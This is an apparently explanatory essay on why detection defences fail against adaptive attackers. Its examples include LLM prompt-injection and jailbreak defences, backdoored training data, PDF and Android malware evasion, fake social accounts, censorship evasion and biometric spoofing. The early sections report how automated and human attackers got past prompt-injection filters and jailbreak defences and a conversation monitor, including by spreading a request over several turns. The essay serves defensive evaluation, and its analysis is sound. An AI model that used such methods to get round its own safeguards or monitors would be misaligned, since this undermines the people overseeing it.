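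In each test, the attacker repeatedly proposed inputs, observed the results, and improved the inputs. Nasr and colleagues did this with mathematical optimisation, a language model trained by trial and error, and an evolutionary search in which a language model suggested changes. They also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. For each defence, they picked the method they thought most likely to work.

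| Type of defence | Assumption | Success rate of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Marking or repeating the user's request | A model reminded of its task will stick to it | Above 95% for both defences tested on prompt injection |
| Training on known attacks | Resistance to known attacks carries over to new ones | 96% to 100% |
| Separate filter | Malicious text looks different from harmless text | Above 90% for three filters, 71% for the fourth |
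| Hidden test of the model's behaviour (MELON) | The attacker does not know the hidden test | 76%, or 95% when the attacker knew the design |

The same defences had seemed very effective against fixed attacks. Marking and repeating the request had let through as few as 1%, and one of the trained models only 2%. The assumption about reminders failed because an injected instruction can appear to be part of the user's task, in which case emphasising the task does not help. The filters failed because many successful injections looked harmless out of context, so catching them would have meant flagging much more ordinary text.

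Keeping MELON's design secret lowered the search's success rate by only 19 percentage points, from 95% to 76%.

Nasr and colleagues warn against comparing the rates across defences, because the benchmarks differed. The tests also favoured the attacker, who had a large computing budget and could see the filters' confidence scores. On a smaller set of scenarios, automated search succeeded 69% of the time and the human competitors 100%. The human figure pools all participants, so it means that at least one person succeeded in each scenario, not that a typical participant did. This is a reasonable measure when one successful attacker can share the method. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters useful against unsophisticated attackers.

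### Matching each assumption to a sign of failure

Pratap and colleagues used much weaker attackers, who did not know which defence was in place and just reused the 100 prompts. They wanted to know why defences fail, so for each of six defences that process a language model's input text, they wrote down its assumption and, before looking at the results, predicted what the data would look like if the assumption were false.

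The prompts were jailbreaks written in fluent language, such as role-play, whereas the defences had mostly been designed against computer-generated strings of odd characters. Pratap and colleagues ran the prompts on six models that anyone can download, and another model judged whether each attack succeeded. With no defence, the success rate averaged 13.3%. Four models refused every prompt, and the other two complied with 24% and 56% of them.

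| Defence | Assumption about attacks | Predicted sign of failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothLLM (changes random characters in several copies and takes a vote) | A short added string does the work and breaks easily | Attacks succeed as often as with no defence, or more often | 15.2% succeeded |
| Erase-and-Check (deletes text from the end and checks the rest) | The attack sits at the end of the prompt | Deleting more changes nothing | 13.2%, whether it deleted 10%, 30% or 50% |
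| Self-Denoised Smoothing (blanks out words and has the model refill them) | Refilling washes the attack out | The model rebuilds the attack | 10.7% on average, but one model improved and another got worse |
| Semantic Smoothing (rewords the prompt) | Rewording breaks the attack | Attacks succeed as often as with no defence, or more often | 16.0% succeeded |
| Sequential monitor (scores a conversation after each turn) | Harm becomes visible as the attack proceeds | Alarms are no more common when attacks succeed | Alarms in 12.1% of successful attacks and 15.1% of other conversations |
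| Perplexity filter (flags statistically unusual text) | Attacks read strangely | Almost no detections at any threshold | No detections in 3,000 records |

Results are clearest when the predicted pattern is unusual. The rate did not change as Erase-and-Check deleted more text, although deleting more should have exposed an attack at the end of the prompt at some point. The method's mathematical guarantee remains correct, but it applies only to harmful prompts with a short string added at the end, and these prompts were not of that kind.

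Other results are weaker. Pratap and colleagues emphasise that SmoothLLM raised one model's rate from 24% to 38%, so the defence seemed to do harm. Chance alone would produce a difference that large about 3% of the time, and they made 30 such comparisons without correcting for multiple comparisons. The sequential monitor's designers had reported that it stopped 93% of attacks on their own benchmark, but they had not specified how to add up the scores, so Pratap and colleagues chose their own rule. The "other conversations" also seem to be mostly failed attacks, so an alarm on one of them would not really be a false alarm. The perplexity filter's designers had already said that it would miss prompts written by people, so the audit confirmed a known limit.

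### Why a defence has to assume something

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* that no designer can remove every assumption from a defense against backdoor attacks. In a backdoor attack, somebody tampers with a small part of the training data so that the finished model responds to a trigger. For example, the attacker might add a red square to 1% of the pictures and label them all "dog". The model then works normally on ordinary pictures but classifies a horse as a dog if the picture contains a red square.

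Defenders usually look for tampered examples by searching for outliers. Khaddaj and colleagues made this difficult by pasting hats onto pictures of cats without changing the labels. The pictures were plausible, and adding a hat to a picture of another animal then pushed the model towards "cat". An attacker may not need to tamper at all. In ImageNet, a standard image collection, a tennis ball already works as a trigger for the class "tennis ball", and other researchers found that antlers push models towards "deer". Nothing in the data distinguishes a planted association from a natural one. The support for this argument is demonstrations, not a formal proof, but it is hard to see how a detector could separate two datasets that might be identical.

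They conclude that all existing defences must assume something about the data or the attack, and sort them into four families.

| Assumption | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| Tampered examples look different from clean ones inside the network | An attacker who knows this can make the two overlap |
| The trigger is small or has a particular form | A hat is neither small nor artificial |
| Tampered examples do not help the model with clean data | Attackers can tamper with pictures whose labels are correct |
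| Common features are enough to learn the task well | Many useful features occur in only a few examples |

Khaddaj and colleagues then propose an assumption of their own, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the data. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average output on examples that have a certain feature, when exactly $k$ of the training examples have it. The feature's strength is

$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k),$$

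which is how much one more example changes the model. One more picture of a rare dog breed helps a lot with that breed, while one more picture containing grass hardly matters. Their argument for the assumption is that if the trigger is not the strongest feature, some natural feature would make a better trigger, and a defender would have no reason to remove the weaker one first. It worked against a range of standard attacks. But clean data also has a strongest feature, so a defender who always removes it will sometimes delete legitimate examples.

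The same applies to checks on users. If forgers can produce recordings identical to genuine ones, a defender has to assume that they will not bother or cannot afford to.

Some defences are still stronger than others. Cryptographic keys depend on an assumption too, but cryptographers state it precisely, suppose that the attacker knows everything except the key, and have tried for decades to refute it. The blink test depended on how forgers happened to train one program, and they could change the training. Nasr and colleagues similarly distinguish a defence that would take more computing power to break than anyone has from one that a cluster of graphics processors can beat in a day.

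Defenders can also judge an assumption by how they would notice its failure. Pratap and colleagues want designers to publish the assumption in a form that others can test. The signs of failure predicted in their audit would also help after deployment, but only if the operator deliberately looks for them. If a perplexity filter never raises an alarm, there may be no attacks or it may be missing all of them. The operator can find out which by regularly sending known attacks through the system.

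### A test for a single assumption

These studies suggest a procedure that a designer can follow before release.

1. Write the assumption down as a claim that could turn out false. "Deepfakes do not blink" is too vague. "At most 2% of fakes blink normally, even when forgers know about the check" can be tested.
2. Build an attack that violates only this assumption, and confirm that it still achieves the attacker's aim.
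3. Run the original and altered attacks through the system with the same threshold, and measure the loss in detection.

Changing only one thing makes a drop in detection easy to interpret. Suppose a detector catches 980 of 1,000 fakes, and the tester then gives the same fakes natural blinking. If it now catches 100, detection has fallen by 88 percentage points, and the detector's other measurements account for only the remaining 10%. The software that adds the blinks might also blur the picture, so the tester should run another copy of the fakes through it without changing the blinks. If the detector catches 950 of those, processing alone explains 3 of the 88 points. Harraq and Aldwairi's controls for pulse detectors followed the same logic.

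Testers can refute some claims without running an experiment. SmoothLLM and similar defences take a vote among altered copies of the input. To guarantee the result, the defender must be confident that more than half of all possible copies would vote the same way. At the usual 95% confidence level, a unanimous vote of $N$ copies gives a lower bound of $0.025^{1/N}$ on that share. This bound is 0.48 for five copies and 0.54 for six, so a defence that uses five can never give the guarantee.

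A small loss is harder to interpret than a large one, because the defence may be good or the attack may be poor. Tramèr and colleagues look for signs of a poor attack. One defence's original evaluation let the attack change every pixel by up to half of the full range, which is enough to turn any picture uniformly grey and leave nothing to classify. The classifier still got some pictures right, so the attack had failed to find changes that must exist. Even a good attack that fails 100 times out of 100 could still have a true success rate of about 3%, which matters if an attacker can try thousands of times.

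The tester should also compare the result with the result without any defence, and try more than one type of attack. In the 2026 audit, DeepSeek-R1 refused all 100 single prompts, but attackers succeeded 75.7% of the time when they spread the request over four turns, even with the monitor running. This procedure covers only attackers, so testing universality requires a separate test on legitimate users who lack the feature.

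### Are the testers too strong?

Many practitioners object that such tests assume attackers who hardly exist. Real phishers blur logos and do not know the detector's parameters, and Facebook's spammers cannot even tell which layer of defense stopped them. Apruzzese and colleagues quote Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, as saying that the expensive part of an attack is engineering a tool that produces varied attacks without obvious marks in common, rather than finding one input that fools a model. He asks why defenders should prioritize this threat when so many other, more common attacks already get through.

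Much weaker attackers also broke these defences. Pratap and colleagues' prompts came from public forums, and six of the ten detectors Carlini and Wagner tested did much worse than claimed against an attacker who did not know they existed. Participants in Nasr and colleagues' competition had limited information about the defences. Skill has also become less of an obstacle. Tramèr and colleagues insisted in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, but five years later automated search succeeded in most of the scenarios where Nasr and colleagues compared it with people.

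Nasr and colleagues say they used a strong attacker to find out whether a defence works at all, not how much effort it takes to break. If a defence survives an attacker who knows everything, the operator does not have to guess what real attackers know. If it fails, the operator learns which assumption it depends on, but not whether anyone will find that assumption worth exploiting.

Berlin's objection is therefore a good reason to measure costs as well. Apruzzese and colleagues ask researchers to include them, and 27% of the 88 papers they surveyed did not mention economics. An attacker can spread the cost of finding an evasion over every target it works on, as with the price of an established account. A tester who reports a 95% success rate should also report what the search cost and how many targets the same attack worked on.

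## Relying on what an attack cannot do without

A forger who learns that a system checks for blinking can add blinking. Other features are harder to change because the attack depends on them. A phishing page has to ask for something worth stealing, and a malicious PDF has to contain the code that does the damage. Tong, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Robustness of ML Classifiers against Realizable Evasion Attacks Using Conserved Features*, call a feature conserved if changing only that feature would break the attack.

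### How this differs from an invariant assumption

An invariant assumption concerns what legitimate users always do, whereas a conserved feature is something that attackers cannot stop doing. The notation used earlier for mimicry makes the difference precise. There, $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of inputs that achieve the attacker's aim and $\mathcal{A}$ is the set that the detector accepts. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the set of inputs that have a certain feature. The feature is conserved if $\mathcal{M} \subseteq \mathcal{C}$, and if the detector rejects everything in $\mathcal{C}$, then

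$$\mathcal{A} \cap \mathcal{M} = \emptyset.$$

If a detector flags something an attack cannot do without, no disguise can work, even for an attacker who knows the rule. For example, Wagner and Soto's first search for a disguised attack found nothing, because the attack needed three system calls that the file server never made.

The guarantee does not cover false alarms, because legitimate users may show the feature too. In the PDF files that Tong and colleagues collected, 86% of the malicious ones contained JavaScript, and so did 4% of the harmless ones. If 1,000 files in a million were malicious, a rule that blocked every file with JavaScript would block 860 malicious files and about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about 2% of its alarms would be real. The rule would also miss the other 14% of malicious files, because JavaScript is conserved only for one family of attacks.

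### Finding what a malicious PDF file must keep

A PDF file is a tree of objects such as pages, images and scripts. Tong and colleagues studied two detectors, SL2013 and Hidost, that record which paths this tree contains, and a third, PDFRate, that looks at content such as how often certain keywords occur. All three reached an AUC above 0.999 on ordinary test files.

They attacked these detectors with EvadeML, a program by other researchers that inserts, deletes and swaps objects in a malicious file. After each round, EvadeML opens the variants in a sandbox (an isolated computer that records what a file does) and keeps the ones that still behave maliciously and that the detector rates least suspicious. It got 84 of 100 malicious files past SL2013 and 98 past Hidost.

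To find the conserved features, Tong and colleagues also used a sandbox:

1. They deleted one object from a malicious file and ran what was left. If the file still misbehaved, the object was not conserved.
2. They replaced each remaining object with one from a harmless file and ran the result again. An object counted as conserved only if both changes stopped the attack.
3. They merged the lists from many files, dropping any feature that had been dispensable at least three times as often as it had been essential.

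This left 8 of SL2013's 6,087 features, 7 of Hidost's 961, and 4 of the 135 in a simplified version of PDFRate that records only whether each item is present. Most involve scripts or the instruction to run something when the file opens. One is the entry that lists the file's pages, which harmless files also have.

A standard statistical method would not have found this list. When Tong and colleagues used one to choose the eight most useful features for SL2013, only three were conserved, and EvadeML easily got past the resulting detector. The method had to keep 510 features before it included all eight conserved ones. Tong and colleagues explain that the best predictors often reflect attackers' laziness, such as leaving out the author's name, which an attacker can easily fix.

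A detector that used only the eight conserved features stopped every EvadeML attack, but it missed 11% of ordinary malicious files when its false alarm rate was 4%. Tong and colleagues therefore kept all the features and used the conserved ones to make training more realistic. They repeatedly simulated an attacker, added the successful evasions to the training data and retrained. The simulated attacker starts from a malicious file's features $x_M$ and looks for altered features $x$ that

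$$\text{minimise } f(x) + \lambda \sum_i (x_i - x_{M,i})^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad x_i = x_{M,i} \text{ for every conserved feature } i,$$

where $f$ is the detector's suspicion score and $\lambda$ sets the cost of each change. Without the condition after "subject to", the simulated attacker may delete the very script that does the damage, and the detector then trains on attacks that could not exist. The table gives the share of 100 test files that EvadeML failed to get past each detector.

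| Detector | Original | Retrained on simulated attacks | Retrained with conserved features fixed | Retrained on EvadeML itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2013 | 16% | 62% | 87% | 96% |
| Hidost | 2% | 70% | 100% | 98% |
| PDFRate | 2% | 100% | – | 96% |
| PDFRate, present or absent only | 100% | 100% | 100% | – |

Detectors retrained on EvadeML itself resisted that attack as well as detectors trained with conserved features fixed, but it was the only attack they had learned to resist. MalGAN, which uses neural networks to decide which harmless features to add to a file, got every file past most of the EvadeML-trained detectors and none past those trained with conserved features fixed.

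Tong and colleagues also designed an attack against the conserved features. PDF allows object names to be spelled in more than one way, but the software that extracted PDFRate's features recognised only the usual spelling. With the names respelled, the files still worked, and a detector using only conserved features caught none of them. The files still contained what the attack needed, but the detector missed it because the features were no longer measured faithfully. The detector trained on all the features, with the conserved ones held fixed, still caught 98%. Tong and colleagues found this surprising and suggested that conserved features may be only part of the solution.

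Their evidence covers one file format, and their definition works only for features that are either present or absent. Their test also changed one object at a time, so it could not rule out that an attacker might avoid needing a listed feature by rearranging several objects together.

### A changed file still has to run

Attackers who alter real software have to respect such limits whether or not a designer has listed them. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, sort the limits into four constraints:

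- The attacker can make only certain changes, such as adding code without removing any.
- The malicious behaviour has to survive them.
- The result has to look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- It also has to survive automatic cleaning, such as the removal of unused code.

Meeting these constraints has side effects. An attacker who adds a harmless-looking function to an app must also add the code that the function depends on, and the detector's features include that code too. If $x$ is the original app's feature vector and $\delta$ is the change the attacker wants, the modified app's feature vector is $x + \delta + \eta$, where $\eta$ is the side effects. These can make the app look more or less suspicious, and the attacker usually cannot calculate them in advance. An evasion that succeeds at $x + \delta$ may therefore fail in a working app.

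The need to keep an app working did not protect the detectors in Pierazzi and colleagues' experiment. They used about 170,000 Android apps, a tenth of them malicious, and two detectors: DREBIN, which adds up a weight for each component it finds in an app, and a hardened version that spreads the weights more evenly so that an attacker has to change more. Their attack copied code from harmless apps into malicious ones in a way that kept the copied code from running. It started from 5,330 malicious apps that DREBIN had caught and 4,108 that the hardened version had caught. Leaving aside apps on which the copying tool crashed, every altered app got past its detector, usually after a few minutes of computing. The attacker knew everything about the detectors.

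An invented example shows why the constraint did not help. Suppose an app's malicious components add up to a score of 5, and the detector flags any score of zero or more. If each harmless component lowers the score by 0.5, the attacker can evade detection by adding eleven of them. If the hardened detector limits each component's weight to 0.25, the attacker needs 21. The conserved features are still in the app, but the harmless ones outweigh them, as the good words did in the spam experiments. A detector whose score could only rise as an app gained components would resist this attack, but it would probably raise more false alarms because it could not use any component as evidence that an app is safe. Another option is to run the app and examine its behaviour, which code that never runs does not affect.

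### Fake accounts and their friends

Social networks provide a test of this approach against real attackers. Sybil accounts are false identities controlled by one person. Early defences against them, such as SybilGuard and SybilLimit, relied on the assumption that fakes could link to one another freely but real users would seldom accept a stranger's friend request. The fakes would therefore be unable to avoid forming a dense cluster with few links to everyone else, and an algorithm could find those links and cut them.

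Yang, Wilson and colleagues checked this in *Uncovering Social Network Sybils in the Wild* (2011), using about 660,000 accounts that Renren, then China's largest social network, had banned as fake. More than 70% had no link to any other fake. The largest connected group contained 63,541 fakes, which had 134,941 links among themselves and 9,848,881 to real users, about 73 times as many. Every group had more links to real users than within itself, so the cluster-finding methods would have found no cluster to remove. The links between fakes also seem to have been accidental, since they appeared at random points in each account's life.

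The belief that people are wary of strangers was partly right. Renren users accepted 26% of friend requests from fakes and 79% of those from normal users. But a fake that sends 200 requests gains about 52 real friends. Fakes also improved their chances by using attractive profile photos and approaching popular users, who accept requests less carefully. A fake can avoid a shortage of friends more easily than a low acceptance rate, because other people decide whether to accept its requests. Yang and colleagues built a detector that combined the acceptance rate with how often an account sent requests and how many of its friends knew each other. Renren used it to ban about 100,000 accounts in six months.

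*Deep Entity Classification* (Xu, Goossen and colleagues, 2021) describes a Facebook detector that relies even more heavily on other people. It ignores an account's own traits and uses those of its neighbours: its friends, its groups, other users of the same device, and their neighbours in turn. An attacker can choose how many friend requests an account sends, but not how many its friends send. The system calculates more than 20,000 such features for each account, mostly averages and other summaries.

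The researchers deliberately left out the account's own traits. An experimental spam detector relied mainly on one of these traits, whether the user had posted a web address. It flagged almost everyone who posted links, and a spammer could avoid it by putting the address in a picture.

The test used 60,000 accounts that had already passed Facebook's earlier checks, half of them abusive. A detector that used each account's own behaviour reached an AUC of 0.81, and the new system reached 0.90. With its threshold set so that 95% of the accounts it flagged were abusive, the new system caught half of the abusive accounts. The behaviour-based detector could not reach that 95% at any threshold.

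In a month of normal operation, human reviewers confirmed at least 97% of the accounts that the system flagged. Facebook estimated that abusive accounts made up 3.8% of all accounts, compared with 5.2% without the system, a reduction of 27%. Attackers had sometimes adapted to earlier detectors within hours, but Xu and colleagues saw no sign of adaptation to this one. A month is a short time to look for adaptation, and most of the researchers worked for Facebook, but the system faced attackers who had a real incentive to get past it.

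An attacker could try to control the neighbours as well, by creating a large group of fake accounts that befriend one another. Xu and colleagues argue, without testing it, that such a group would look suspicious if it stayed isolated, and that any links to real users would bring in data the attacker does not control. Taking over a real account is more direct, because the account comes with its real friends. The researchers also trained the system on hijacked accounts, but reported its accuracy only for all kinds of abuse together. The system also has little information to use when an account has few connections.

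### Ranking detection rules by what attackers can change

The same question applies to the detection rules that security teams write by hand. David Bianco's Pyramid of Pain, an influential diagram, orders the clues that attackers leave by how hard each one is for them to change. In 2023 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, part of the American non-profit organisation MITRE, turned this idea into a five-level score.

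| Level | What the rule looks for | What the attacker must do to avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A value such as a file name | Change the value |
| 2 | Something specific to a tool the attacker brings | Modify the tool |
| 3 | Something specific to a tool already on the victim's computer | Do without that tool |
| 4 | Behaviour common to some ways of carrying out a technique | Use a substantially different way |
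| 5 | Behaviour common to every way of carrying it out | Give up the technique |

The center calls behaviour at the top level "invariant", meaning that attackers cannot avoid it. Such behaviour is a conserved feature, which is almost the opposite of an invariant assumption about legitimate users.

One of the center's examples is a rule for detecting AdFind, a program that lists the users and computers on a company network. The rule raises an alarm if the program file has a certain name and the command contains certain options. The options are specific to the tool, which would put the rule at level 2. But the rule requires both conditions, so it scores 1 because an attacker only has to rename the file to evade it. Checking the original name stored inside the program instead of the file name raises the rule to level 2, because the attacker then has to edit or rebuild the program.

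Higher levels tend to bring more false alarms. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense notes that a rule matching one exact file is very precise, and that precision is harder to achieve at higher levels. Adams, Daszczyszak and Luke (2024), in *Summiting the Pyramid*, recommend starting with signals that appear however the attacker carries out the technique, then choosing those most specific to malicious use, and then adding exceptions for harmless activity. The exceptions should depend on values that are hard for an attacker to change, or the attacker can evade detection by matching them. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Summiting the Pyramid v3.0.0* adds a way to judge ambiguous behaviour by the other techniques that occur alongside it.

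A rule can also be hard to evade and still cover only one way of attacking. Windows, for example, lets an intruder schedule a program to run later by typing a command, using a script or editing the system's settings directly. *Beyond the Heatmap* (Feffer, 2026) proposes counting how many of the known ways a set of rules can detect, so a team would report "2 of 8" instead of marking the technique as covered. This is more informative, but the count depends on the list of known ways, which the project drew from MITRE's catalogue of techniques and a public collection of tests. An attacker who finds a ninth way lowers the true coverage without changing the reported figure. The difficulty scores are also standard ratings, and Feffer reports no test of whether attackers take longer to get around the higher-scoring rules.

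### A censor and an ordinary user

Conserved features are hard to rely on in censorship, because the person evading the detector is an ordinary user who can reach a blocked service in many ways. Encryption hides the content of traffic, so the censor has to recognise the service from the sizes, directions and timing of the packets, the small units in which data travels. To block a connection before much data gets through, the censor has to decide after the first few packets.

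In *NetGuise*, Wu, Divakaran and Gurusamy (2026) measured how well a user could disguise those packets. Their software runs on the user's computer and on a cooperating relay beyond the censor. It can enlarge and delay packets, but it cannot shrink them, send them early, or change their number, order or direction. The conserved features are therefore the sequence of directions and a minimum size and delay for each packet. The table shows how often a censor that judged the first 30 packets or fewer mistook a blocked application's traffic for that of a particular permitted application.

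| What the software knows | First traffic collection (VANT) | Second traffic collection (UTMobileNet) |
|---|---|---|
| All the early packets in advance | 82.0% | 81.8% |
| Only the packets so far | 33.2% | 5.6% |

The upper row is a theoretical limit, because in live use nobody knows the later packets when the first one leaves. Even in that setting, success fell to 43.5% after four rounds in which the censor and the software both retrained. Evasion also dropped substantially when the censor watched for longer or ignored the features that are easiest to change. Watching for longer takes more memory and lets more data through before the censor decides.

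The lower row favors the censor less than it appears to, because users can try again. If attempts were independent, a user with a 5.6% chance each time would have a 94% chance of getting through at least once in 50 tries. Real attempts may not be independent, and the censor could block the relay's address after a few failures.

The conserved features in this study come largely from its own rules about what the software may do. Reaching a blocked service does not require a particular number of packets, and a different tool might split the data or add empty packets. The user and the relay control both ends of the connection, so they can agree on almost any pattern. Someone who sends a malicious PDF has less freedom because the file has to work in the victim's software, and a fake account needs real people to accept it. Features seem to be better conserved when they are determined by someone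 the attacker does not control.

### Is a conserved feature just another assumption?

A designer who calls a feature conserved assumes that the attacker has a certain aim and certain tools. Critics can object that this assumption is as much a guess as the belief that deepfakes do not blink. Wagner and Soto's three system calls were conserved only while the two wanted an interactive command prompt. When they settled for a hidden administrator account, the set $\mathcal{M}$ grew to include attacks without those calls, and the guarantee no longer applied. An attacker can also keep the aim and change the method, as with the 14% of malicious PDF files that contained no JavaScript.

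Designers can easily mistake what attackers usually do for what an attack requires. Jiang and colleagues found that research on botnets widely assumed that a few controllers direct the hijacked computers, and that computers in the same botnet behave alike. Both assumptions describe how botnets usually worked. A botnet needs some way to receive orders, but its computers can behave differently from one another while carrying them out.

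Supporters of conserved features can accept all this and still prefer them. A designer can test part of the assumption before release by removing the feature from known attacks and checking whether they still work, as Tong and colleagues did. A designer cannot test exclusivity this way, because it depends on what forgers will learn to do later. Evasion may also force the attacker to give up part of what the attack was meant to gain. Wagner and Soto's intruder had to give up the command prompt, whereas a forger who adds blinking gives up nothing. That loss adds to the forging cost, and the attacker cannot spread it over many victims as they could the cost of a word list or a stolen account.

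A designer can also use conserved features without basing the whole decision on them. Using them to limit the simulated attacks in training protected the PDF detectors even when the respelled names hid the features. It is less clear how complete the list of conserved features has to be. When Tong and colleagues fixed only the features involving JavaScript, which an expert would probably have chosen, SL2013 stopped every EvadeML attack, but Hidost stopped only 53%, compared with 100% when they fixed all seven.

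## Combining several checks and planning for failure

Tong and colleagues' respelled PDF files evaded the detector that used only conserved features, but not the one that used all the features. A system that uses several kinds of evidence can still work when one kind fails. How well it works then depends on the rule that combines the evidence and on whether one attack can defeat several checks at once.

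### Three ways to combine checks

Suppose a bank has three checks, each of which legitimate users pass 99% of the time and attackers 5% of the time. Suppose also that the checks are independent, so passing one does not make a legitimate user or an attacker more likely to pass the next. If the bank admits only people who pass all three, attackers get through $0.05^3$, or 0.0125%, of the time, but $1 - 0.99^3$, or 2.97%, of legitimate users fail at least one check.

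| Rule | Miss rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| One check alone | 5% | 1% |
| All three must pass | 0.0125% | 2.97% |
| Two of the three must pass | 0.73% | 0.03% |
| Any one is enough | 14.3% | 0.0001% |

On the service used in earlier examples, with 1,000 attacks per million sessions, the all-must-pass rule would reject about 29,700 legitimate sessions, and only about 3% of its rejections would be attacks. The two-of-three rule would reject about 300 legitimate sessions and still stop 99% of the attacks. In theory, it rejects fewer legitimate sessions and misses fewer attacks than a single check.

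A rule that accepts anyone who passes a single check has the same problem as a fallback, since attackers can pick whichever check suits them. But it also admits people who lack one of the features. A doctoral thesis by Momin cites a NIST estimate that software cannot extract usable fingerprints from about 2% of people, such as manual workers with cuts on their fingertips. A rule that requires passing every check, including a fingerprint check, shuts these people out.

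A system can also add up the scores behind the verdicts, so that a strong result makes up for a weak one. Suppose a face and a fingerprint each score between 0 and 1, and the bank requires a total of at least 1.2. A customer with a blurred photograph (0.5) and a clear fingerprint (0.9) gets in with 1.4. An impostor whose own face and finger score 0.2 each totals only 0.4 and is rejected. But with a perfect copy of the customer's fingerprint, the impostor scores 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 and gets in despite having the wrong face.

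### When one tool defeats every check

The figures in the table depend on independence. Suppose an attacker has a tool that defeats all three checks together in 3% of attempts. If $\beta$ is that share and $q$ is the chance of passing each check when the tool fails, the chance of passing all three is

$$\beta + (1-\beta)\,q^3.$$

A common-cause failure occurs when one action or tool defeats several checks at once. With $\beta$ at 3%, attackers get through about 3% of the time, some 240 times as often as we would predict if the checks failed independently. Adding a fourth check that the same tool defeats would leave the rate at 3%.

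Testing each check separately would not reveal the problem, because even if $q$ is 2.1%, attackers still pass each check 5% of the time overall. Testers have to run the same attacks through all the checks and count how often all of them fail at once. A hundred attempts with the tool would have a 95% chance of exposing the common cause. Confirming the 0.0125% figure would take about 24,000 attempts without a success. In practice, such figures usually come from multiplying the failure rates of the individual checks, which is accurate only if the checks fail independently.

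If the same 1% of legitimate users fail every check, the all-must-pass rule rejects only that 1%, instead of the 2.97% it would reject if failures were independent. But the any-one rule rejects the same 1%, so having alternative checks doesn't help those users.

Nilforushan, Sugiura and colleagues (2026) found in *Are Web Agents Still Detectable?* that web agents that disguised only their browser or only their behaviour were still detectable, while agents that disguised both passed all the tested checks. Checking both browser and behaviour made the disguise harder to build, but anyone who obtains a finished tool can pass both checks.

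### Forging one trait out of two

Biometrics is the best-measured case of combining several checks. A multimodal system combines several traits, such as a face and a fingerprint, and designers commonly believed that an impostor would have to forge all of them.

Ling, Rodrigues and Lee (2009), in *Uma Nova Abordagem Robusta de Fusão Biométrica*, tested this belief on a system that combined face and fingerprint recognition. They made up "virtual" users by pairing faces and fingerprints from separate public collections. To simulate a perfect forgery, they gave each impostor a genuine image of the victim's face and left the impostor's own fingerprint unchanged. The system combined the scores $s_1$ and $s_2$ with a standard rule, the likelihood ratio:

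$$z = \frac{p(s_1 \mid \text{genuine})}{p(s_1 \mid \text{impostor})}\cdot\frac{p(s_2 \mid \text{genuine})}{p(s_2 \mid \text{impostor})}.$$

A threshold that admitted 0.1% of ordinary impostors admitted 42.99% of impostors with the victim's face, because the system multiplies the ratios for the two scores. If a face score is 10,000 times as common among genuine users as among impostors, and a fingerprint score is 50 times as common among impostors as among genuine users, the product is 10,000/50 = 200, which still favours accepting the impostor.

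Ling and colleagues then changed the model of impostors. They assumed that 1% of impostors attempt a forgery, choosing the face, the fingerprint or both equally often, and that attempts succeed 70% of the time for faces and 30% for fingerprints. Under these assumptions, about 0.4% of impostors present a convincing forged face with their own finger. A good face score can therefore multiply the odds by at most about 250, so the product in the example falls from 200 to at most 5. The new rule admitted 4.33% of impostors with a forged face, and another based on fuzzy logic admitted 4.71%. Both rates are more than 40 times the rate for ordinary impostors. Ling and colleagues set the difficulty of forging each trait by judgement. *Robustness of multimodal biometric fusion methods against spoof attacks* (2009) had introduced rules of the same two kinds earlier that year.

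Other researchers soon found the same weakness. Johnson, Tan and Schuckers (2010), in *Multimodal fusion vulnerability to non-zero effort (spoof) imposters*, proposed a method for testing systems when an impostor forges only some traits, and applied it to face, iris and fingerprint scores. *Evaluation of biometric spoofing in a multimodal system* (2010) reports that false acceptances rose dramatically whichever of two traits the impostor forged, and notes that a system with more sensors has more places to attack.

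These early studies assumed or simulated forgeries that score as well as the real trait. Akhtar, Fumera and colleagues, in *Robustness Analysis of Likelihood Ratio Score Fusion Rule for Multimodal Biometric Systems*, simulated weaker forgeries using the scores of 517 people. One pairing of face and fingerprint matchers was set to admit 1% of ordinary impostors. It admitted more than half of impostors with forged fingerprints once the forgeries' scores moved just over 15% of the way from impostors' scores to genuine users' scores. Forged faces raised the rate more slowly because the fingerprint matcher separated people better and the fusion rule therefore relied on it more.

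### What happened with real forgeries

Biggio, Fumera and colleagues (2016) used physical forgeries in *Statistical Meta-Analysis of Presentation Attacks for Secure Multibiometric Systems*. The fake fingerprints were made with the owners' cooperation from materials such as silicone, gelatin and Play-Doh. The fake faces were warped photographs, videos on a mobile device, and photographs with the eyes cut out so the attacker could blink through them. As in the 2009 study, the researchers paired faces and fingers from different people. They compared ten rules, each set to reject 2% of legitimate users. The table shows the share of impostors admitted under six of them.

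| Rule | No forgery | Forged fingerprint, own face | Forged face, own fingerprint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the scores | 0.0% | 23.2% | 15.3% |
| Multiply the scores | 0.0% | 23.4% | 4.9% |
| Use the lower score (all must pass) | 3.8% | 53.5% | 9.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 0.0% | 37.8% | 3.1% |
| Likelihood ratio that expects perfect forgeries | 0.4% | 49.8% | 4.0% |
| Classifier trained on simulated forgeries | 0.0% | 17.9% | 19.1% |

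Most rules stopped nearly every ordinary impostor, so a normal test would have found almost nothing wrong with them. The rule requiring users to pass both checks did worst against forged fingerprints, although it seems to require two forgeries. Because legitimate users must also pass both checks, the designer can keep false alarms at 2% only by lowering the threshold for each, and the impostor's own face then often passes.

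The rule that expects perfect forgeries also did worse against fake fingerprints than the ordinary likelihood ratio. Real forgeries scored between an impostor's own trait and the genuine one, and Biggio and colleagues argue that planning for perfect copies gives too pessimistic a trade-off. Their classifier, trained on a range of imperfect forgeries, had the lowest rate for fingerprints but the highest for faces. If half of all impostors forged nothing and the rest were split evenly between forging a fingerprint and forging a face, simply multiplying the scores would have admitted the fewest, 7.1% against 9.3%. The figures varied so much between runs that small differences between rules mean little. For added scores, the standard deviation around the 23.2% was 14 points.

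Even so, a single trait is not the better choice, because a system that checks only fingerprints has no other check once somebody forges one. *Possibility of spoof attack against robustness of multibiometric authentication systems* (2011) reports that combined systems were generally, but not always, more robust than single-trait ones.

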